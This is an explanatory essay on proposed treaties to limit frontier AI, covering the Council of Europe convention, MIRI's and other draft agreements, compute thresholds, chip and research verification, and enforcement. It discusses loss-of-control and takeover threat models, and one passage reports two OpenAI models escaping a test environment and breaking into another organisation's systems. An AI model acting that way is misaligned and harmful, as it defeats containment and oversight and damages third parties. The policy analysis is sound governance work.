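# Proposals for a binding international treaty limiting frontier AI

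## What a binding AI treaty would add to existing law

A binding treaty is a written agreement that creates duties under international law for the states that join it. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and some politicians have proposed one to limit or halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No such treaty is in force as of December 2026. Governments have produced political declarations on AI risk, which create no legal duties, and one convention on AI and human rights, which still lacks the ratifications to take effect. The texts that would cap AI development are drafts by researchers and campaigners.

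Many of the proposals are mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is hard to define in law because officials need something they can check. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, defines it as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody can safely test for. Drafters therefore tend to regulate the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on a computer. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The same draft rates an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at 990 trillion FLOP/s. A thousand of these chips running at full speed for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, would perform roughly 10^24 FLOP.

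A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a treaty would prohibit a training run or require approval for it. It is imprecise because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. It is still useful because people can estimate how much computation a run will use before it starts.

Negotiators first agree on a treaty's text and open it for signature. Signing shows that a state intends to join, but the treaty binds the state only once the state has ratified it, meaning formally accepted its duties, and the treaty has entered into force. Entry into force usually requires a minimum number of ratifications and can come years after the first signature.

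### The Council of Europe convention

The closest existing precedent is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (CETS 225), which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Negotiations began in spring 2022 and took about two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). The Council's explanatory report on the convention (2024) lists eleven observer states that took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan but not China.

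The Council of Europe's convention on AI (2024) requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that keep AI systems consistent with human rights, protect democratic processes and judicial independence, and provide for transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. Anyone whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have a way to complain and enough information to contest the decision. Parties must also assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and where appropriate require testing before first use. Because the convention repeatedly uses the words "adopt or maintain", a state whose laws are already adequate need not pass new ones. The explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, adds that no provision aims to create new human rights obligations.

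These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, which includes nearly all frontier AI development, each state can either apply the convention's principles to companies directly or declare that it will take "other appropriate measures". These may include voluntary measures, according to the explanatory report. Norway has promised to apply the principles directly, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

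For frontier AI, the convention's exemptions matter more than its duties. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though other international law still governs them. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model of any size and keep it for internal research without the convention applying. Once training is over and the company releases the model, the Council of Europe expects the model to comply in principle, including in how the company designed and developed it.

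The convention provides for light supervision, with no international inspectors or sanctions. A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the member governments, discusses how the convention is working and can recommend interpretations or propose amendments. Each party reports to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, and sets up an independent oversight mechanism at home. Parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means, and can leave on a little over three months' notice.

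Even this modest instrument has been slow to take effect. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed the EU and 20 states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, as signatories. Only the EU had ratified the convention, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four would have to come from members. If all four arrived before the end of December 2026, the convention's waiting period would put the start date at 1 April 2027.

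CETS 225 is only a partial precedent. It shows that a varied group of states, including the United States, could agree within about two years on a text that will legally bind the states that ratify it. But it does not limit how capable a model may be or how much computation may go into it. Its closest provision requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. Each party makes that judgment for itself, and the clause covers only the use of AI systems, so a government could ban some kind of automated surveillance and still let its companies train any model they liked.

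States could later try to add a capability limit, since the convention's preamble foresees "further instruments" on specific issues, but the convention is a poor basis for one. Its defence exemption comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, so military laboratories would probably escape any limit that the organisation adopted. China, which took no part in the drafting, could join only after entry into force and by invitation, with the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

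### Framework conventions and the CIGI proposal

CETS 225 is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general principles and institutions and leaves specific limits to later agreements, called protocols, which states negotiate and ratify separately. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes this as a two-step process in which states deliberately leave the obligations in the first treaty underspecified.

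The ozone regime is the standard example of a framework convention successfully followed by a protocol with binding limits. States agreed in the Vienna Convention of 1985 to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer, but set no schedule for cutting any particular chemical. The Montreal Protocol set one for the main ozone-destroying substances two years later and entered into force in 1989. Climate negotiators used the same design, with slower results. They adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, but the first binding emission targets, in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, took effect only in 2005, and the United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The ozone regime moved faster partly because only a few firms made the ozone-destroying chemicals, and they could see substitutes coming. Frontier AI also comes from a few firms, but a state that gave it up would have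 no obvious substitute.

The fullest attempt to fit the model to advanced AI is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It proposes a convention with three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks, and making decisions about its future in a way that people everywhere could accept as legitimate. The convention itself would contain little beyond these aims, some principles and a conference of the parties. Protocols would contain the specific commitments, on subjects ranging from benefit sharing to military AI.

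The urgent work would go into an early protocol on public safety, covering weaponization and loss of human control. It would sort AI systems into four tiers by assessed risk:

- Systems of negligible global risk would face no common international restrictions.
- Systems of manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common global standards.
- Only an international joint laboratory could develop and run systems of tolerable but higher risk. The purpose is to stop rival companies and countries from cutting corners on safety in a race.
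- Nobody could develop systems of unacceptable risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed.

A political council would set the thresholds and decide on enforcement, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

Several features of the plan are meant to save time. States could negotiate the safety protocol immediately, without first settling harder disputes such as how to distribute AI profits. A core group could adopt it first and bring in other countries later. Where scientists disagreed about how dangerous a type of system was, regulators would use the more cautious estimates, so that a lack of consensus would not by itself delay a decision. The restrictions would also adjust as capabilities and safety research progressed. Few systems would leave the lower tiers if capabilities advanced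 slowly and safety research went well. If capabilities advanced faster than control methods, even the joint laboratory would refrain from training the most powerful models it could.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not specify the content of the limits, including which systems belong in which tier. They concede that the science of assessing such risks is in its infancy and that much of the technology for monitoring computation is not ready. Limiting the protocol to a core group of states would also be a problem, because a treaty binds only its parties. If a leading AI power stayed out, the protocol would not bind a state whose restraint mattered most. Cass-Beggs and colleagues in effect accept this by insisting that the protocol must eventually apply universally.

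Any framework convention faces a trade-off between early agreement and binding limits. States sign general principles easily because they have to change little to comply. They leave the harder part, a numerical limit that laboratories must stay below, to a later negotiation, where each government can delay, dilute the text or stay out. The wait was short for ozone but lasted more than a decade for climate, and a comparable wait for AI could outlast the period in which limits would do any good. Partly for this reason, Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid: a broad convention that includes specific duties from the start where states agree on them. That seems sensible, but it helps least with a cap on frontier AI, because states have not agreed on one. Framework conventions still appeal to governments, and Singapore suggested a UN framework convention on AI in 2026.

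### The argument for a worldwide shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants the prohibition first and regards gradual measures as close to worthless. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of the largest models for six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wrote that nuclear-armed states should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from such runs.

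In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, but according to *Book Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the claim is about superintelligence built under something like present conditions, with something close to current techniques.

Supporters of a treaty argue that developers do not know how to make a superintelligent system reliably pursue the goals they intend. By default, humans would therefore lose control of it, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives as the book's thesis. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI says a global agreement is needed because a system that escaped control and was much more capable than humans would threaten people everywhere, whichever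 country had built it. On this argument, a country cannot protect itself by halting only its own laboratories, since the work can continue or restart abroad, so the limits have to cover every state able to do the work.

The treaty's limits also have to hold against states that disagree with them. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, concedes that some governments might be reckless enough to go ahead, and concludes that a ban needs monitoring and strict enforcement. Soares told The Spectator that states should back the treaty with military force as a last resort. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence alone would come too late. The ban also has to cover the large training runs that lead to it, which is why MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,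 centres on the scale of AI training.

Most of these steps follow fairly easily if the opening premise is true, but critics mainly reject the premise that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would escape human control and kill everyone. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on open questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle. Alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, might be easier than they think. A misaligned system might try to overthrow humanity and fail. Unforeseeable events before the first superhuman system might also change the odds. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* is harsher, objecting that the book offers thought experiments in support of an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

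Other critics think a halt would do harm even if the danger is real. The post *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, and that alignment researchers made poor progress before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 because they had no general-purpose system to study. This is a fair account of the field's early years, but it is a weaker argument against a freeze now, because researchers could still study models far more capable than GPT-3. The author raises an objection that is harder to answer in a comment on the post, opposing even an achievable global pause on the grounds that a world government strong enough to enforce it would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

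Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue for a treaty without relying on the near-certainty in the book's title. They claim only that nobody can currently rule out a catastrophe, and that a risk which crosses borders calls for common rules. But this argument supports a less restrictive treaty. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at a few per cent has good reason to want licensing, monitoring and a power to stop particular projects, but much less reason to accept an indefinite ban that states would enforce by war if necessary.

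## What the draft treaties would prohibit, and who would decide

The proposals differ mainly in what triggers a limit. Five would impose limits once a training run passed a fixed amount of computation: the agreement that MIRI's technical governance team drafted in November 2025; *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI; Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC); the AITreaty.org open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*; and the plan of the protest group PauseAI (2024). The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) proposal would use a similar threshold to reserve advanced AI for a single international body. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, states would stop a project only when public experts judged it too dangerous. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists examples of uses and capabilities to prohibit and leaves the treaty text to governments.

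| Proposal | What sets off the limit | Limit | Body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Training computation | Approval from 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Council of the US and China |
| *A Narrow Path* | Training computation | Licence from 10^25 FLOP, ban above 10^27 | National regulators |
| TAISC | Training computation | Joint laboratory only above 10^23 FLOP, ban above 2.5 × 10^25 | Joint laboratory, between the two limits |
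| AITreaty.org letter | Training computation | Cap that falls over time | Compliance commission |
| PauseAI | Computation, model size or expected ability | No training above 10^25 FLOP unless safety is certain | International AI safety agency |
| MAGIC | Training computation | Consortium only above 10^24 FLOP | The consortium and its member states |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Finding of unacceptable risk | Pause | AI safety institutes |
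| Red Lines call | Forbidden use or capability | Ban | Left to negotiation |

### Fixed limits on computation

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare four proposals that set a numerical limit on training compute, of which MIRI's is the lowest. Under MIRI's agreement, no party could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP or let anyone on its territory do so. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the agreement would prohibit training runs as large as some that companies have already completed. Companies could still run finished models, including existing versions of ChatGPT.

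By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models exceeded the proposed limit on training compute, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. MIRI accepts that nobody can now stop people from using these models, but its draft would limit how much people can improve them. It would set a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The government concerned would report the run beforehand and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could authorise exceptions for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars,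 even above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone could train below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach that threshold, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident.

The largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities would have the computing power of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have to move every larger cluster into declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. This supports the limit on training, because 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP. Anyone trying to get there faster outside those facilities would have to link more chips, which would itself be a violation.

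MIRI chose a threshold of 10^24 FLOP because it expects models of that scale to be safe with current algorithms, and because a low threshold leaves a margin for improvements in algorithms. It describes its numbers as guesses.

*A Narrow Path*, which aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, sets the ban a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* has the same ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten report that *A Narrow Path* also limits processing speed, requiring licences from 10^17 FLOP/s and banning speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, which is the speed of about 10,000 H100s. For a developer confined to one cluster, the speed limit would probably be the tighter constraint, because a cluster at the maximum speed would perform only about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in six months and take more than three years to reach 10^27.

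The proposed limits vary widely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above an agreed amount of computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives the threshold in that draft as 10^21 FLOP. This is a millionth of the ceiling in the later *A Narrow Path*, whose lead author is also Miotti, the director of ControlAI. The gap suggests that the numbers partly reflect what drafters think governments might accept. A high ceiling affects fewer companies but leaves less room for error if dangerous capabilities arrive early.

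Under TAISC, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and it would also research how to align them. No one, including the laboratory, could train models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The AITreaty.org letter outlines similar measures: compute thresholds with a procedure to lower them, a collaborative safety laboratory modelled on CERN (the European physics laboratory), and a commission to monitor compliance. It also proposes shared access to safe models, so that countries have less reason to race to build their own.

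PauseAI's October 2024 draft covers any general model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), uses more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4. Developers could train such a model only if they could guarantee its safety. In the February 2025 version, PauseAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4 comparison with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. A test-score threshold can cover an efficient model that falls below a computation limit. But regulators would have to forecast the score before training, and developers would have an interest in forecasting a low one.

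### The effect of better algorithms

A fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. MIRI uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Its draft would require approval for training above 10^22 FLOP and ban training above 10^24 FLOP. At the estimated rate, progress would close that hundredfold gap in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). A developer could then use 10^22 FLOP, without approval, to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. *A Narrow Path* also has a hundredfold gap, which would close in the same time.

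The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken sooner. To give the same protection, the largest permitted cluster would have to shrink threefold each year, from 16 H100-equivalents to one in about two and a half years. After that, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which MIRI considers undesirable even if possible.

These times depend heavily on the rate of progress. The hundredfold gap would last 6.6 years if the required computation halved each year, but only two years if it fell tenfold each year. The threefold estimate is old for this field, and the current rate may be higher if AI systems are speeding up the research. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

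This is why MIRI would restrict research as well as training. The restrictions would cover research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which they would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

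The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to defend in a free society. MIRI itself says such restrictions are normally a bad idea. The main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private researchers produced it. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that rule is constitutional. AI methods are far more widely known than bomb designs were in 1946, and a technique developed for a medical model may work just as well in a general one.

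The alternative to banning research is to keep lowering the thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found suggestions ranging from an annual review to a revision every couple of months. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, MIRI's ban would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years to hold capabilities steady, and it would cover much more ordinary work. A research ban could help even if it didn't stop all progress. If it slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the threshold would take about 11 years to fall that far.

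### Who would control the limits

The thresholds would need revision, so the power to revise them matters about as much as the initial numbers. MIRI's draft gives that power to an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. In an emergency, the director of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Either government could therefore block a lasting change, whether it loosened or tightened the rules. Because better algorithms make any fixed threshold less restrictive, a deadlock would gradually loosen the treaty.

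MIRI had earlier preferred a broader body. The draft on If Anyone Builds It has a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, which decides most matters by majority. It also allows training to go ahead if the regulator does not reply within 30 days, whereas the November 2025 text requires written approval from both powers. MIRI justifies the smaller council by saying that most frontier development takes place in the two countries and that fewer members can act faster. The other parties would have to accept limits they could not vote on.

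*A Narrow Path* gives national regulators a major role in licensing and says they should be adequately independent of political decision-making. The forum post *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* doubts that this would work in China, and uses cases from Chinese technology, financial and energy regulation to argue that a treaty has to allow for each country's domestic politics. The problem is smaller in MIRI's draft, which would require American inspectors to approve Chinese training runs directly, but China might find that much harder to accept.

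### Limits that depend on a finding of danger

Otto Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in 2024. It builds on the "if-then commitments" that the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended that year. These commitments take effect if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would decide when AI had reached that point. Barten thought all AI at the time was far below it, so the treaty would not have halted any training when it first took effect.

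Scholefield and colleagues proposed a more detailed version, in which models above a compute threshold would be scrutinized but not automatically illegal. The institutes would examine these models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings, and accredited private auditors could check the developers' security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk of loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse, the state would have to pause the project. Ideally the treaty would also cover military models, and it would make no exception for an international laboratory.

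If tests were inconclusive, the outcome would depend on who carried the burden of proof. Barten's article puts it on developers. To build more general systems, they would have to show that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year, which Barten gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues are less clear. They want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. Depending on how cautious it was, an institute could read this as banning uncertain projects until developers proved them safe, or as allowing them all to continue.

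Current tests cannot support a figure like 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Bad results are also hard to interpret, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti, a researcher they cite, suggests designing tests that would persuade sceptical policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

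MIRI objects that the world might recognise the danger too late. Nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more invasive monitoring. Meanwhile, AI chips would keep spreading and become harder to track. In its earlier draft, MIRI acknowledges that states might prefer steps that merely keep a shutdown possible, but advises against them because the situation may not become much clearer in time.

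The main argument for a conditional duty is that governments and companies might accept it sooner. Barten argued that many people find an immediate global pause politically unpalatable because human-level AI could be a long way off and the technology does a lot of good. Some in the industry seem to take a similar view. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories of an industry letter that July did not want a pause but were concerned about how AI was advancing. Companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support. The letter followed a breach in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another organisation's systems.

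That episode partly supports both arguments. It suggests that people are more willing to accept a conditional duty than an immediate halt, but also that they can notice a serious warning and still prefer to carry on, so a treaty with a vague trigger might never lead to a halt. The best answer to MIRI would be to require a halt by default whenever tests were inconclusive. But because tests are so immature, that rule could stop frontier training almost at once, and the treaty would lose much of its political advantage.

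### Forbidden capabilities and a single developer

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its examples of forbidden uses include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and using it for mass surveillance. It also suggests forbidding certain capabilities, such as systems that can copy or substantially improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down. These examples are suggestions for negotiators, not treaty articles. As of early December 2026, no such treaty is in force. The deadline was always ambitious, since it allowed about 15 months and even the Council of Europe's convention took longer to negotiate.

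Red lines on use are easier to write because they cover acts governments can already define, such as ordering a nuclear launch. They do little to restrain frontier development, since a company could respect all of them and still train ever more capable models. Red lines on capability would restrain development, but inspectors may be unable to tell whether a model can copy itself until after it is trained. A prohibition on superintelligence has the same difficulty. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for one in 2025, to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development would be safe. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. A treaty based on red lines or a prohibition on superintelligence would probably still need a compute threshold or an early testing regime.

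In 2023, researchers proposed a Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at a human level across cognitive tasks. Member states would jointly support the consortium, share its benefits fairly and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development, but companies could still build AI for narrow purposes. Scholefield and colleagues set the threshold for advanced AI at 10^24 FLOP, the same as in MIRI's proposed ban. MIRI would stop all development above that threshold, whereas MAGIC would continue it in a highly secure laboratory without competition.

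Removing competition would not by itself make the work safe. A commenter on the forum post *International treaty for global compute caps* calls exempting an international consortium a very bad idea, because the argument for a cap is that nobody, including an international organisation, knows how to build AGI safely. The objection is strong if the consortium trains whatever it can, but weaker if it has its own limit, as TAISC's laboratory does.

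Even if a superintelligence were aligned, MIRI warns, whoever controlled it might gain unrivalled economic, military or technological power. MIRI's example is a private company, where one to ten people might hold control, but a consortium with a legal monopoly could concentrate power in much the same way. Its member governments would share formal authority, but its staff and host country would have physical access to the system. PauseAI's April 2026 proposal would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the deployment of any superhuman system, even a safe one, including because they objected to the values its developers had given it. The veto would give smaller states a say, but they could use it only once the system existed, and it would work only if whoever held the system complied.

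## How compliance would be verified and enforced, and how limits would end

The United States and China would each limit their own laboratories on the understanding that the other was doing the same, but neither would trust the other without checking. The more detailed proposals therefore depend on verification, the ways parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight of these proposals, divide verification into three tasks: monitoring the AI chips that governments have declared, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared chips, meaning those outside the facilities that inspectors monitor.

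### Monitoring declared chips

Inspectors would begin by counting and tracking chips, which requires no new technology. Under MIRI's agreement, each government would register its chip clusters with the treaty's technical body, giving the location, type and number of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could visit each site, check the chips against the register and install cameras to make sure none left.

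Inspectors would also need to know whether the chips were training a new model or running a finished one, which the agreement would still allow. They could measure a site's power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the operator's declared jobs to check whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips, because chips that train a model together currently have to exchange far more data than chips that run one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but outside links only fast enough to carry a model's answers.

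Scher and Thiergart think most of these methods need years of research, although inspectors with physical access could often verify compliance instead. Rerunning jobs would require a data centre that both governments trusted with their secrets. The estimate MIRI uses is that chips able to report reliably on their own use, even when a capable state tried to tamper with them, are two to five years away. Military and intelligence sites would be even harder to monitor. MIRI's proposal would give foreign inspectors less access to the most sensitive facilities, which are probably the ones a rival would worry about most.

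If inspectors could not tell what a chip was computing, they could require the owner to switch it off and then confirm that it stayed off, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first task to remain manageable even if thresholds fall. Their judgment is purely technical, however, and switching off a commercial data centre would cost its owner a great deal of money. Governments would probably resist ordering a shutdown when inspectors were merely unsure what the chips were computing.

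### Tracking new chips

A few companies control the supply of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that advanced factories need. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging to installation in a declared facility, so they would know how many new chips existed and where each had gone. A factory that could not provide this tracking would have to stop making AI chips. The parties could also cap annual production, so that no state could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

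The system would need the cooperation of China, which is developing its own supply chain, and of Taiwan, which might be unable to join the treaty. MIRI suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Smuggling is a more immediate weakness, and MIRI estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Secret chip factories are less of a concern for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think that plants able to make frontier chips are too large and complex to build covertly.

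Tracking chip production would not locate chips that already exist. But if the tracking worked, governments would have to find those chips only once, at the start, because no new ones could reach unmonitored sites.

### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this third task would fail first as thresholds were lowered. Under a lower threshold, a smaller site could break the rules, and smaller sites employ fewer people, use less power and look more like ordinary buildings.

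Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI located far fewer chips than it traced to owners. The facilities it identified house about three million, or 15% of the total. Governments could find more, since Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, but that roughly a million might stay unaccounted for.

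Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their large cooling equipment. This figure comes from a single study using public data, in which an automated classifier found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study tested only sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state did try to hide one, nobody could completely rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

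The time a site needs to reach the threshold is the threshold divided by the combined speed of its chips. If an H100 performs 10^15 FLOP/s and a training run uses 40% of this capacity, each chip contributes 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

| H100s at the site | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | About 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
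| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

MIRI's own times for 16 chips are shorter because it assumes faster, lower-precision arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

Satellites alone could not enforce MIRI's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. They can reliably detect sites with 10,000 or more H100s, but a site with 1,000 would reach the threshold in a month. A site just under the detection limit would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so satellites alone could not enforce any ban set much below 10^26 FLOP. The ceiling in *A Narrow Path* is higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and its separate cap on processing speed, equal to about 10,000 H100s, is close to the detection limit.

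Negotiators would have to choose between a high threshold, which is easier to verify but permits more capable models, and a low one, whose verification depends on sales records, informants and domestic police. The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty made a choice like the first when they left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect. With AI, though, a high threshold would become more dangerous as algorithms improved.

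MIRI thinks finding sites with 10,000 chips is relatively easy, is unsure about sites with 1,000, and says it may become quite difficult below 100. Its draft sets a 120-day deadline, but the timetable in the appendix allows until the second year for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. The appendix seems more realistic, and it implies that the treaty would start with a gap among the smallest clusters it covers.

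### Checking limits on research

Limits on AI research would be harder to verify than limits on chips, because research gives inspectors little to count. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created around half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's agreement would let anyone keep that much hardware without monitoring, and Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters.

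Scher lists 28 possible checks, most of them aimed at people and organisations. Officials could interview researchers who had worked on banned topics and track where they now worked. Whistleblowers could report secret projects in return for money or asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants who report financial misconduct 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Auditors could work full time inside former AI laboratories, much as US regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. An AI system could screen an organisation's code for banned work and show inspectors only what it flagged. This would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would need to be able to trust the system.

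Enforcement is easier because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and most would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A secret team would also eventually need a large cluster to test its ideas, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at scale. If the team used a monitored cluster, inspectors could review the training code for unfamiliar methods.

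But AI systems are taking over more of AI research. Once they can do most of it, a secret project would need few human experts, so there would be fewer people to interview or to blow the whistle. Scher is uncertain whether governments could verify a research ban, and warns that they could misuse their verification powers for surveillance and political repression. The checks seem good enough to deter companies and most scientists, but not to assure one great power that the other has no small secret programme.

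### Enforcement

Under MIRI's proposed export controls, parties would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to states outside the agreement, which would also give those states a reason to join. If one party suspected another of cheating, the accused party would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, require the party to give up chips or call for sanctions.

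If a state or group persisted in trying to build superintelligence, parties would normally begin with economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, they could disrupt the project with cyber operations, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force.

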